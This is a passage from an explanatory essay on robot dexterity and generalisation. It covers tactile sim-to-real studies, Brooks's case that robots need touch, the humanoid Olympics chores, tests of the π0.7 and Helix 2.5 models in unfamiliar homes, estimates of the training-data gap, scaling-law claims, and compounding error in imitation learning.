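In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, Lin, Sachdev and colleagues (2025) tested their policies on a real robot, a Fourier GR1 humanoid with two multi-fingered hands. The policies used depth cameras and no touch sensing. The robot grasped an object and moved it to a goal in 62.3% of trials, lifted a large box with both hands in 80%, and passed a block from one hand to the other in 52.5%.

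The robot had more help than AlphaNIST. Engineers put virtual markers on each simulated object and rewarded the robot for moving its fingertips toward them, so moving the markers from the sides of the box to its bottom edges changed how the robot lifted it. A person also spent up to 30 seconds per task using a simulated robot to play with the objects, which supplied useful starting poses. The robot learned the handover in three of ten training runs with these poses and in none without them.

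Touch is harder to simulate than depth images, but a rough version can be enough. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Reality Gap*, trained policies in simulation for a five-fingered hand with 120 touch sensors on each fingertip, then ran them on the real hand without further training. For every virtual sensor $j$ on fingertip $i$, the simulator finds the nearest point on the object. If the sensor has sunk a distance $d_{ij}$ into the surface, the simulator treats the contact as a spring of stiffness $k$. It then calculates two summaries for each fingertip:

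$$F_i = \sum_j k\,d_{ij}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_j d_{ij}}$$

Here $F_i$ is the total force, $p_{ij}$ is the position of a sensor, and $\mu_i$ is the centre of pressure. This reduces the 600 readings to 20 numbers, one force and three coordinates per fingertip. The real sensors can also supply these numbers. They leave out sideways force, so the policy can't directly detect when an object begins to slip.

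The hand had to turn a cube by a quarter turn, again and again, about one axis. Zhao, Dong and colleagues ran ten real trials with each set of inputs:

| What the policy received | Average quarter turns in a row |
|---|---|
| Touch and the cube's orientation | 25.1 |
| Touch only | 11.2 |
| Orientation and points of contact, but no force | 7.5 |
| Orientation only | 1.1 |

An electronic sensor inside the cube supplied its orientation. Touch was clearly more valuable than orientation here, but the last row makes touch look more necessary than it is. The policy never received the cube's position, so without touch it had little information about where the cube was. OpenAI's hand turned a block without touch because cameras supplied the block's position. Fingertip contact can also help locate an object, even when the fingers block the view.

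The same hand learned to grip with the force an operator requested. In simulation, the policy practised by catching objects that fell into its upturned palm. Training a policy to pick objects up from a table instead tends to produce precarious two-finger pinches that exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator. On the real hand, grip force rose roughly in proportion to the command, which matters for a hand that has to hold anything from ripe fruit to a hammer.

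Some jobs depend on force more than position. A robot can open a lever-handled door by putting its hand in the right place and pushing down, but a round knob turns only if the fingers squeeze hard enough. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TMA*, trained a G1 humanoid in simulation to open doors with round knobs, then tested it on a real robot. Its fingertip sensors measured sideways force $s$ as well as the force $n$ pressing into the knob. The policy received $n$, the direction of the sideways force, and the angle

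$$\alpha = \arctan(s/n)$$

A finger slips when $\alpha$, the angle between its contact force and the surface normal, reaches $\arctan\mu$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the limit is about 27 degrees. A finger that presses with 10 newtons and pushes sideways with 3 is at about 17 degrees, so it doesn't slip. The robot isn't given $\mu$ or the stiffness of the knob's spring, so it relies on a form of rapid motor adaptation that uses touch as well as movement data from the last two seconds.

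This policy outperformed two alternatives on all four commercial knobs tested, with ten trials each. One alternative had no touch sensing, and its hand drifted off the knob. Its joint angles gave little warning because outside forces barely move the hand's gears. The other sensed only whether each finger was touching, and it often gripped the knob but failed to open the door. It also lacked the two-second memory, so the real tests don't show how much of the improvement came from measuring force and how much from remembering it. A simulated comparison that changed only the touch signal found a modest advantage for force, with 80.9% success against 73.6% for simple contact.

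Chen and colleagues made the real task easier. They put tape on the knobs to increase friction and used a printed marker to locate them. The robot stood still throughout, and the door counted as open after moving 15 degrees.

### The case against learning without touch

Brooks, whose warning about falling humanoids came up earlier, spends most of the same essay arguing that humanoids won't become dexterous with current training methods. His argument has three premises.

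The first is that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The four kinds of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Brooks also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the one she finally gets.

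Brooks's second premise is that the earlier successes of end-to-end learning depended on input that engineers had carefully prepared. In end-to-end learning, one network learns the whole path from input to output. Speech recognisers usually receive sound already split into frequency bands by methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks used a structure, modelled on the visual cortex, that detects the same pattern anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text cut into common pieces of words.

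The third premise is that no such preparation exists for touch. People can record and replay a voice or a scene, but not what a fingertip feels. In 2025, Figure and Tesla chose videos of people doing chores as training data. Brooks concludes that this training will fail because the videos leave out information that dexterity requires.

### How well the premises hold up

The match experiment shows how much a person relies on touch, but that person had learned to light matches with working fingertips. One reader of the essay pointed out that losing a familiar input is different from learning without it. Another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires. He also gave a better example than the match, which is feeling for the right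 object in the inside pocket of a bag, where none of a robot's cameras can see.

The experiment also mainly shows a loss of speed, because the woman did light the match. Brooks is inconsistent about whether speed matters. He told one reader that humanoid makers are betting on matching human dexterity at human speed, and another that his argument wasn't about speed because current methods can't learn the tasks at all. A fourfold slowdown supports the first claim but gives little support to the second. A robot that needs half a minute per match could still be useful if it worked all night.

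A given task may need far fewer than the 17,000 touch receptors people have. The hand that Zhao, Dong and colleagues trained kept a cube turning using 20 numbers from 600 sensors. But a cube is an easy object, and finding a key among coins by feel would surely take more touch data.

Recent results support the second premise. The centre of pressure and the slip angle $\alpha$ are both carefully prepared inputs. Performance also depended heavily on how the cube's orientation was described. When Zhao, Dong and colleagues replaced their six-number description with a common four-number one, in which two different sets of numbers can mean the same orientation, the average number of quarter turns fell from 25.1 to 2.9. But these examples also show that a research team can design useful touch inputs without a century of telephone engineering to draw on.

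The third premise is largely true of human touch, but robots can get touch data in other ways. A simulator produces it along with the motion, and a robot with sensors in its fingers can record its own. Brooks himself describes an MIT device that fixes a robot hand alongside the operator's hand. The operator moves the robot's fingers and feels resistance at the joints, while sensors in the robot hand record the contact. These sources are tiny compared with online video, and simulated touch is still crude, so touch data remains scarce.

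The narrow form of the conclusion is that ordinary video alone won't produce human-level dexterity, and Brooks limited himself to that claim in reply to one reader. The broad form is that robots need rich touch to do skilled manual work. Teleoperation is a useful test of the broad form. If a person can do a job through a robot while seeing only camera images, then the images contain enough information for that job, at least for someone who already knows how objects behave. The experts who teleoperated humanoids in the table and door tests described earlier mostly succeeded, so vision can substitute for touch in many chores. Camera images show a towel stretching or a handle turning, but they show very little of how hard a finger is pressing.

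### The humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), chose 15 chores to expose what learning from demonstrations couldn't yet do. Holson works closely with Brooks, who cites the challenge in his essay. Holson lists four weaknesses of the method: operators don't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, they can do little with its fingers except open and close them, they get no sense of touch, and the robot is precise only to about 1 to 3 cm. Robots can fold towels because that takes no force feedback, fine finger control, touch or greater precision, while each of his chores needs at least one of these. To win a medal, a robot has to do a chore autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did.

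IHMC Robotics won the first bronze medal in October 2025 by getting a robot through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. That December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported attempts at most of the list. The company, which also made π0.5, took its newer VLA model, π0.6, and trained it further on demonstrations of each chore, with under nine hours of data for most of them. In April 2026, GMT8 Press's *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) credited the Chinese company Robot Era with faster times on three chores. The hardest chore in each event had these results:

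| Event | Gold-medal chore | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Pull open a self-closing door and go through | Physical Intelligence did it |
| Laundry | Hang a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out | Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide for the sleeve |
| Tools | Turn a key in a lock | Physical Intelligence did it, starting with the key on a table; Robot Era was 25% faster |
| Fingertips | Peel an orange by hand | Physical Intelligence used a tool; Robot Era reportedly used only its hands |
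| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Physical Intelligence did it |

Scientific American reported that Holson had expected the challenges to take years, and that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. That total appears to include the orange, which the company didn't count because the tool was against the rules.

A medal requires only one good run. Across the chores, Physical Intelligence's robots had an average success rate of 52% and got an average of 72% of the way through. The company says it didn't do everything it could to raise those rates. It had also made the task involving keys easier for its robot. Holson wanted someone to drop a key ring into the robot's hand and the robot to sort out the right key without putting the ring down.

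Even so, the results count against the broad form of the argument about touch. Spreading peanut butter and turning a key both depend on forces that cameras capture only indirectly, and robots guided mainly by cameras did both, though inconsistently. The results don't test the narrow form, because the robots learned from demonstrations on robots, not from videos of people. They also don't show that touch is unimportant, since the failures could come from missing touch, too little training or a clumsy gripper. Separating these causes would require comparing performance on the same chores with and without touch sensors.

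Peeling an orange is the most informative case because Holson chose it to require both high force and high fingertip precision. If Robot Era's hand can peel one repeatedly, jointed fingers have done something that a two-finger gripper couldn't. But the reported 35% speed advantage over Physical Intelligence doesn't measure how often the hand succeeds.

### Strength and wear

Holson guessed that the dress shirt task was 3 to 10 years away, partly because buttons are difficult and a strong, dexterous hand has to be small enough to fit inside a sleeve. The size of the hand is a hardware problem that better training can't solve. Two-finger grippers date from the mid-1960s and still dominate industry, where one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of parallel-jaw gripper. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial work.

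Research teams' experience mostly supports him. Andrychowicz and colleagues called breakages one of their main challenges, and repairs changed the hand enough that they had to collect some results at different times. Lin and colleagues said the lack of reliable hardware heavily constrained them. Each of their robot hands had six powered degrees of freedom, far fewer than a human hand, and they believed the same method would produce more dexterity with better hands.

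Dexterity is difficult partly because a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, such as the one on Tesla's Optimus humanoid, has no room for all its motors, so cables connect the fingers to motors elsewhere. Holson worked with a 22-degree-of-freedom hand in 2008 and found it very hard to control and to keep at the right tension. He ended up using the robot's other hand, a large two-finger gripper, for most teleoperated tasks.

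Cables and tendons also wear out. Akkaya and colleagues more than tripled the life of the wrist tendon by fitting a larger pulley, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long. They also set each motor's maximum torque by hand, as low as the task allowed, to prevent damage. These gains are large for a laboratory, but paid work is much more demanding. A hand that closes once every five seconds during an eight-hour shift closes 5,760 times a day, or about 1.4 million times in a year of 250 working days.

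The doorknob tests show how little strength some hands have to spare. Chen and colleagues capped the simulated force reading at 20 newtons in each direction, based on measurements with the real sensors. If 20 newtons is also close to the most a finger can press, four fingers supply 80 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they could apply at most 1.2 newton-metres of torque to a knob 3 cm in radius. The stiffest springs in the simulation need 1.05 newton-metres to turn the knob by half a radian, about 29 degrees. At a friction coefficient of 0.4, the limit falls to 0.96 newton-metres and the fingers slip. The stuck jar lid described earlier would need almost twice the torque these fingers could apply to it.

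Soft fingertips improve grip but are easily damaged. The doorknob policy did noticeably worse after its fingertip pads were damaged, because lower friction can make it physically impossible to apply the required torque, however well the policy senses the contact. Touch sensors have to sit in or under the same pads, where they are exposed to the same impacts. Kitchen work adds water and grease, and Holson suggests that wet chores will need splash-resistant hands or plenty of spares.

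Two-finger grippers avoid much of this trouble, and AlphaNIST and Physical Intelligence both show that they can do more than you would expect from their shape. A gripper that can't roll a peg between its fingers can put the peg down and pick it up again at a better angle. This takes extra time and requires a free surface nearby. A robot has such a surface at a workbench but may not have one on a ladder or with its arm inside a cupboard.

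## Generalisation: demonstrations, robot data and unfamiliar tasks

AlphaNIST's policy could learn by trial and error alone because one short rule defined success and a simulator supplied the position of every part. A robot tidying an unfamiliar kitchen has neither advantage, so many developers start with recordings of people doing the work, then use RL to make the robot faster and more dependable. A policy trained this way is useful in a new home only if it can handle situations its recordings don't cover.

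### Four kinds of novelty

How far a policy has generalised beyond its recordings depends on what was new in the test. For a robot trained to fold towels, the easiest change is a familiar towel in a new position on the table. A new object, such as a thicker towel, is harder. A new place also changes the height of the table, the light and the space to move. The hardest change is a new task, such as folding a fitted sheet when no recording shows anyone folding one.

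Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. The chores in Holson's challenge were difficult for Physical Intelligence's robots but not new, because the robots had trained on demonstrations of each one.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

Most attempts to handle all four kinds of novelty use a VLA model. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence in detail.

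It starts from a vision-language model, a network that can already answer questions about pictures because it has trained on images and text from the web. π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3, with about 4 billion parameters. This network supplies knowledge, such as what a sponge looks like, that would take a very long time to collect with robots.

The model receives up to four camera views, several seconds of past images, the robot's joint angles and an instruction such as "clean the kitchen". A separate network with the same design breaks the instruction into steps, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also produce images of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. These give the model details that are hard to put into words, such as where to hold the handle.

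An output network with 860 million parameters, the *action expert*, then produces the movement. It starts with random numbers for the next 50 sets of joint targets and adjusts them in five rounds to form a plausible motion. The random start is useful because demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach round the left of a bottle and half round the right, a network that predicted their average would push the hand into the bottle, but the action expert produces a movement round one side. Most of the robots use 50 sets of targets a second, so one output covers a second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 sets, then switches to a new sequence based on fresh images.

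Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements more probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)]$$

Here $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next stretch of recorded actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ the recent observations and $C_t$ the instructions. The policy gradient for RL contains the same logarithm but multiplies it by the advantage, which measures how well each action turned out. Without the advantage, training copies a clumsy demonstration as faithfully as a good one.

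Ai and colleagues address this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and including these labels in $C_t$. When the robot works, its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained models with and without them on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry-folding recordings, and on all of them. The robot improved with each addition of labelled data, but adding weaker recordings without labels could make it worse. The labels also let π0.7 learn from failed attempts and from robots trained earlier with RL.

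A humanoid has to balance while it does chores. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control layer, trained entirely in simulation, that handles balance, and a second network above it that uses cameras and touch sensors to direct the whole body. Even a humanoid that learns its chores from people may therefore depend on simulated practice to stay upright.

### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

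In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled robot running π0.5 in three homes that were absent from its training data. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, doing familiar chores with objects it had not seen before.

Only about 400 hours of the training data came from that kind of robot. To find out what the rest contributed, Physical Intelligence retrained the model with parts of the data left out. On tasks like those in training, the full model succeeded 83% of the time. Its success rate fell to 57% without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, but only to 82% without web data. In tests further from the training data, the full model followed 94% of instructions, compared with 80% without web data and 33% without the recordings from other homes. Web data apparently helps a robot recognise what an unusual request refers to, but leaving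 out the recordings from other homes reduced performance more in every comparison.

π0.7 went through 14 scenarios in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, with three to six instructions in each. Ai and colleagues report that it followed instructions much better than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6. These, too, were mainly tests of new places and new wording.

Figure ran a much larger test in September 2026. "We rented 30 homes in the Bay Area," Adcock (2026), the company's founder, announced. A humanoid running a model called Helix 2.5 tidied toys, folded towels and made beds in them. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of Figure's write-up, gives the full counts. The comparison policy had the same design and the same task data, but no pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people at work:

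| Task | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 | 87 of 140 |
| Put 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 | 56 of 140 |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 | 94 of 140 |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The scoring was strict. An attempt failed if even one toy was left on the floor or if a person intervened for safety. If the attempts at each toy were independent, a 40% success rate with 14 toys would mean the robot cleared about 94% of individual toys. The time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

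Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the task data. The test therefore covered new positions, objects and places, but not new tasks, because Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each chore on data from elsewhere. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that none of the chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, a very large collection.

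The comparison policy started from random parameters, so the large difference shows that pretraining on Index is far better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than starting from a vision-language model, as most VLA developers do and as Figure did with its previous model, Helix 02. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half the task data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the places where Figure tested it. That is encouraging, but the two models differ in too many ways to credit Index with all of the improvement.

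极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology magazine, reports two objections from competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, took the 183 failures as proof that imitation learning does not generalise. Ensslen's standard is that a robot should work everywhere, every time, which confuses reliability with generalisation. A rise from 8% to 56% in homes that neither policy had trained in is generalisation in the ordinary sense, though Zhao is right that this isn't enough for a customer.

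The homes may also have been easier than most. The article's writer thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. An empty rental also has no residents to undo the robot's work, such as a child who takes toys back out of the basket.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is another VLA model trained on human demonstrations. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, says that such systems can do complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data. It gives no number of homes, trials or successes for Google's model. The claim is too broad for VLA models in general, since Figure's robot made beds that were absent from its training data about two times in three, but it is more accurate for new tasks.

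### The air fryer

In the best-known test of a new task, Physical Intelligence first asked a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had not collected demonstrations. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job.

A person then talked the robot through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". This worked much better. After several sessions, the company used the spoken instructions to train the network that breaks a task into steps. The robot could then do the task by itself about as well as it had with live coaching. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot at any stage.

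Physical Intelligence then searched the training data extensively for places where the robot could have learned about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings, from a home where a robot had closed an air fryer. One was labelled "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other involved putting the basket at the left of the counter. DROID, a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm, also contained relevant material. The web data probably provided general knowledge of air fryers as well.

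These findings mean that air fryers were not completely new to the robot. The result is still not trivial, because closing a basket is a small part of the job and the recordings looked quite different from what the robot did in the test. But the task was new to the robot only on its first, unaided attempt, which it didn't finish. By the time it succeeded alone, it had been trained on that particular task, though in words rather than movements.

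π0.7 did better on shorter tasks. It pressed the plunger of a coffee maker, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped headphones with a cloth, all without recordings made for those tasks. It also handled an unfamiliar robot, folding shirts on a pair of large industrial arms although all of its laundry recordings came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert teleoperators trying shirt folding on those arms for the first time. The robot gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, whereas the demonstrators in the recordings had tilted the gripper.

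Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and range from 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. They warn that with so much data it is hard to establish that any task is unseen, since a related skill may be present under another label. They argue that this matters little in practice, because users benefit whether a behaviour is wholly new or a new combination of old parts. That is a fair argument for a task such as wiping headphones, but the distinction matters more for predictions. A robot that only recombines old parts will fail at tasks that need a part no recording contains, and nobody can list those parts beforehand.

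### A gap of 100,000 years

If success depends on the variety of recordings, the next problem is getting enough of them. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that goes into a large language model, and pointed out that robots have nothing comparable. Reading day and night for that long would take 877 million hours and, at 240 words a minute, cover about 12.6 trillion words. The robot recordings used to train π0.5 total a little over 10,000 hours, smaller by a factor of nearly 90,000.

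Using the number to forecast how long robots will take to catch up requires three assumptions. The first is that an hour of reading is equivalent to an hour of movement, although an hour of robot data contains 180,000 sets of joint targets as well as video, much of it repetitive. The second is that robots have to learn everything from movement, whereas a VLA model begins with a network already trained on much of that text. The third is that robots need about as much data as language models do, but they could need much less, or more.

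The rate of collection matters just as much. In Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company reports that people around the world upload 30 minutes of video per second to its app, which is 4.9 years of human work a day. The table shows how long different sources would take to supply 100,000 years of data, and how long they would take if robots needed only a hundredth of that:

| Source | 100,000 years of data | 1,000 years of data |
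|---|---|---|
| 1,000 teleoperators, 2,000 hours a year each | 440 years | 4.4 years |
| Figure's app at 30 minutes per second | 56 years | 7 months |
| The same app, if a tenth of the video is usable | 560 years | 5.6 years |
| 15,000 robots working 16 hours a day | 10 years | 5 weeks |

The answers range from five weeks to more than five centuries, so the 100,000-year estimate can't support a date by itself. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase, which would cut 56 years to about seven months. Progress since Figure announced Index has been slower than that. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that weekly contributors had risen from 44,000 to more than 90,000, but the flow of video had risen only from 30 to 35 minutes per second.

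Hours are also a poor measure of training data, because the thousandth hour of folding the same towel teaches a robot very little. Ai and colleagues tested this by removing a fifth of π0.7's robot data. Performance on unfamiliar short tasks fell substantially when they removed the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks, but held up much better when they removed a random fifth. Figure also counts variety, and reports 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places per 1,000 hours of Index.

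### Where more data could come from

Teleoperation gives the most direct data because it records the robot's own joint movements and camera images. But it is slow, needs a robot for every operator, and usually doesn't record touch.

Wearable and hand-held devices let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person does the chore using a hand-held gripper with a camera on it, so the recordings show the gripper's movements from its own viewpoint. *RDT2* describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of such recordings from many homes, about as much as π0.5's robot data. People can take these devices anywhere, but the method works best for robots with the same kind of gripper, and the recordings don't show how a robot's arm should reach round an obstacle.

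Ordinary video of people is the cheapest data to collect in bulk, but human hands differ from robot hands, and the camera doesn't record forces. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reported that a robot had learned to navigate from human video alone, but navigation involves only walking speed and direction. For handling objects, human video seems to help a robot already trained on plenty of robot data. Physical Intelligence found that a model without robot pretraining represented human and robot recordings completely separately. As the robot data became more varied, the two representations overlapped more, and the model made better use of the human video.

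Brooks predicted that training on video would not produce dexterity, and Helix 2.5 is some evidence against part of that prediction. Training on recordings of people took Figure's robot from 8% to 56%, so the recordings evidently contain a lot that a robot can use. But handling towels, toys and bedding requires little of the force control that Brooks considers missing, and the robot still had to learn each chore from separate task data.

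Simulation can supply unlimited hours of training data, including forces. It works well for rigid objects, so it complements video, which can show how a towel folds but doesn't record how strongly a plug resists.

Robots working for customers could become the largest source of training data. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, calls this a flywheel, because useful robots collect experience that makes them more useful, so people buy more of them. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview with Patel, he argued that household work suits this kind of learning because a badly folded shirt is easy to notice and fold again, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. People nearby also have a reason to help, and spoken corrections are enough once a robot is competent, as the air-fryer coaching later confirmed.

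However, customers buy robots for work the robots can already do. According to *Media Monitor*, Agility Robotics' machines handle only simple jobs such as moving bins. Fifteen thousand robots moving bins would collect Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in a decade, but none of it would be about kitchens. Data from deployed robots can widen a robot's abilities only if owners let it try jobs slightly beyond its current range and accept the failures.

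### Scaling laws: what the curves measure

Developers of language models can predict how much a larger training run will improve a model, because the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a *scaling law*, as data, parameters and compute increase. If robots had a scaling law, companies could plan to reach general competence by buying more data and compute.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argued in 2025 that robot models improve with scale. The company trained models of different sizes and tested how accurately they predicted the next action in recordings of a long task left out of the training data. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. According to 极客公园, the company continued to increase data and model size with GEN-1 and GEN-1.5.

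Figure's scaling law uses the same kind of measure. As 智东西 explains, the company pretrained four models on different amounts of Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. It then compared how well they predicted actions in recordings they had not seen. The error fell with each doubling, and a curve through the three smaller models predicted the result of the largest almost exactly. A common form for such a curve is

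$$L(D) = L_\infty + a\,D^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $D$ the amount of data, and $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. If Figure used this form, three models were just enough to fix the three constants, which leaves a single point to test the curve. That point fitted very well, but three doublings are a short stretch from which to predict a hundredfold increase.

Neither curve measures task success, although Fox writes that the model's "performance improved consistently" with more data. Prediction error is averaged over every moment of a recording, but many failures happen in just a few moments, so the simulated parkour humanoid could copy its teachers closely and still stall on a tall obstacle. A model can also complete a task despite prediction errors. With the large arms, π0.7 folded the shirts using a grip from above, which would count as an error if the recordings showed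 a tilted gripper.

Figure has published success rates for only two conditions, with Index and without it. These show that pretraining helps, but not how quickly success rises as Index grows. If the failure rate falls in proportion to $D^{-b}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, then cutting failures from 44% to 1% would take 44 times as much data for $b = 1$ and about 1,900 times as much for $b = 0.5$.

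Levine, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can …*, makes the stronger claim that once a model can remix what it has learned, "the capabilities are going up more than linearly with the amount of data". Ai and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to this claim than a curve of prediction error because they measure how well robots perform tasks. They show that more data helps and that varied data helps more, but they compare only a few large subsets of data, too few to establish the shape of a curve.

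### Whether more data will be enough

Figure says in a heading that "Generalization is a Data Problem". Levine takes a more qualified view. He told Patel that household robots don't need profoundly different ideas, but do need common sense, continual learning and the right combination of existing methods. He added that finding that combination could be as hard as inventing something new.

According to *Media Monitor*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that the methods behind language models do not work for robotics and that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed. His view has some credibility because Agility sells humanoids and would benefit if the optimists were right.

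The evidence supports the optimists on new objects and new places. Recordings from more homes improved π0.5, and human recordings improved Helix 2.5, in comparisons that changed only the training data. Another tenfold increase in data would probably bring some further improvement. The sceptics have a better case on new tasks, where success rates are lower and the developer chose the tasks, which were mostly short.

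The air-fryer test suggests that the two sides may be arguing about the wrong thing. π0.7 could make each movement when a person named them one at a time, but it failed to put them together unaided. A model that can plan, watch the outcome and revise its plan might fix that, even if more recordings of arms moving would not. 极客公园 says that OpenAI's GPT-6 has already changed what some roboticists expect of generalisation, because it can attempt an unfamiliar task, learn from the result and correct itself. Physical Intelligence also hopes that future models will reason about how to do a task and then review what happened. If such planning proves necessary, LeCun would be partly right, because copying more demonstrations would not be enough, but the solution would rely on the language models that he considers a poor guide to robotics.

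Planning would not help with a stuck jar lid, because the hard part is controlling the fingers. So how much planning helps probably depends on the task, and a fair test needs tasks that the developer did not pick. Such tests became easier on 13 October 2026, when Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers run its latest models on their own robots.

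## Reliability: reinforcement learning on real robots

Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. Robots also fail too often at much simpler tasks. Jonathan Hurst answered "Not reliably" when a reporter asked him, for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), whether Agility's humanoid could handle any set of stairs or any doorway.

Reliability is how often a robot completes a task without failure or human help, over many attempts. Policies trained only to copy people tend not to be reliable enough, partly because small copying errors can grow.

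### Why copied behaviour drifts

Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a mug from recordings in which the hand always approached along nearly the same path. On one attempt, its hand strays 1 cm to the left. The camera now shows the mug from an angle not in the recordings, so the next movement is partly a guess and may take the hand further off course. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad it can get. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured on situations from the demonstrations, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps,

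$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's expected total cost and $J(\hat\pi)$ the copy's. One factor of $T$ appears because the first mistake can come at any step, and the other because every later step can then go wrong too. For a task of 100 steps and an error chance of one in 1,000, the bound allows 10 bad steps on average. A robot that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.1. If the task is twice as long, these figures become 40 and 0.2. The bound is a worst case, and many real tasks are more forgiving, but in some problems the cost does grow this fast.

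The standard remedy is to collect data in the situations where the copy ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot runs its own policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation, and the program retrains the policy on all the data so far. After a few rounds, the data include examples of a hand 1 cm to the left of the mug and the movement that brings it back. Xue, Ben and colleagues trained their camera-based humanoid policy similarly, with a teacher network as the expert.

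With this kind of data, the extra cost is at most about $u\,\varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, and $u$ is the most one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the robot's hand is slightly off course, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But even an expert can't undo a dropped egg, so $u$ can then be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

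These bounds suit choices such as chess moves, where a copy can match the expert exactly most of the time. A robot's joint targets are continuous, so nearly every action is slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the demonstrator moves smoothly and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away on their own. Their proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each needs corrections that would destabilise the other, so a policy that copies the corrections will make errors grow in one of them. If errors grew by 5% per step, a 1 mm error would become 13 cm after 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second.

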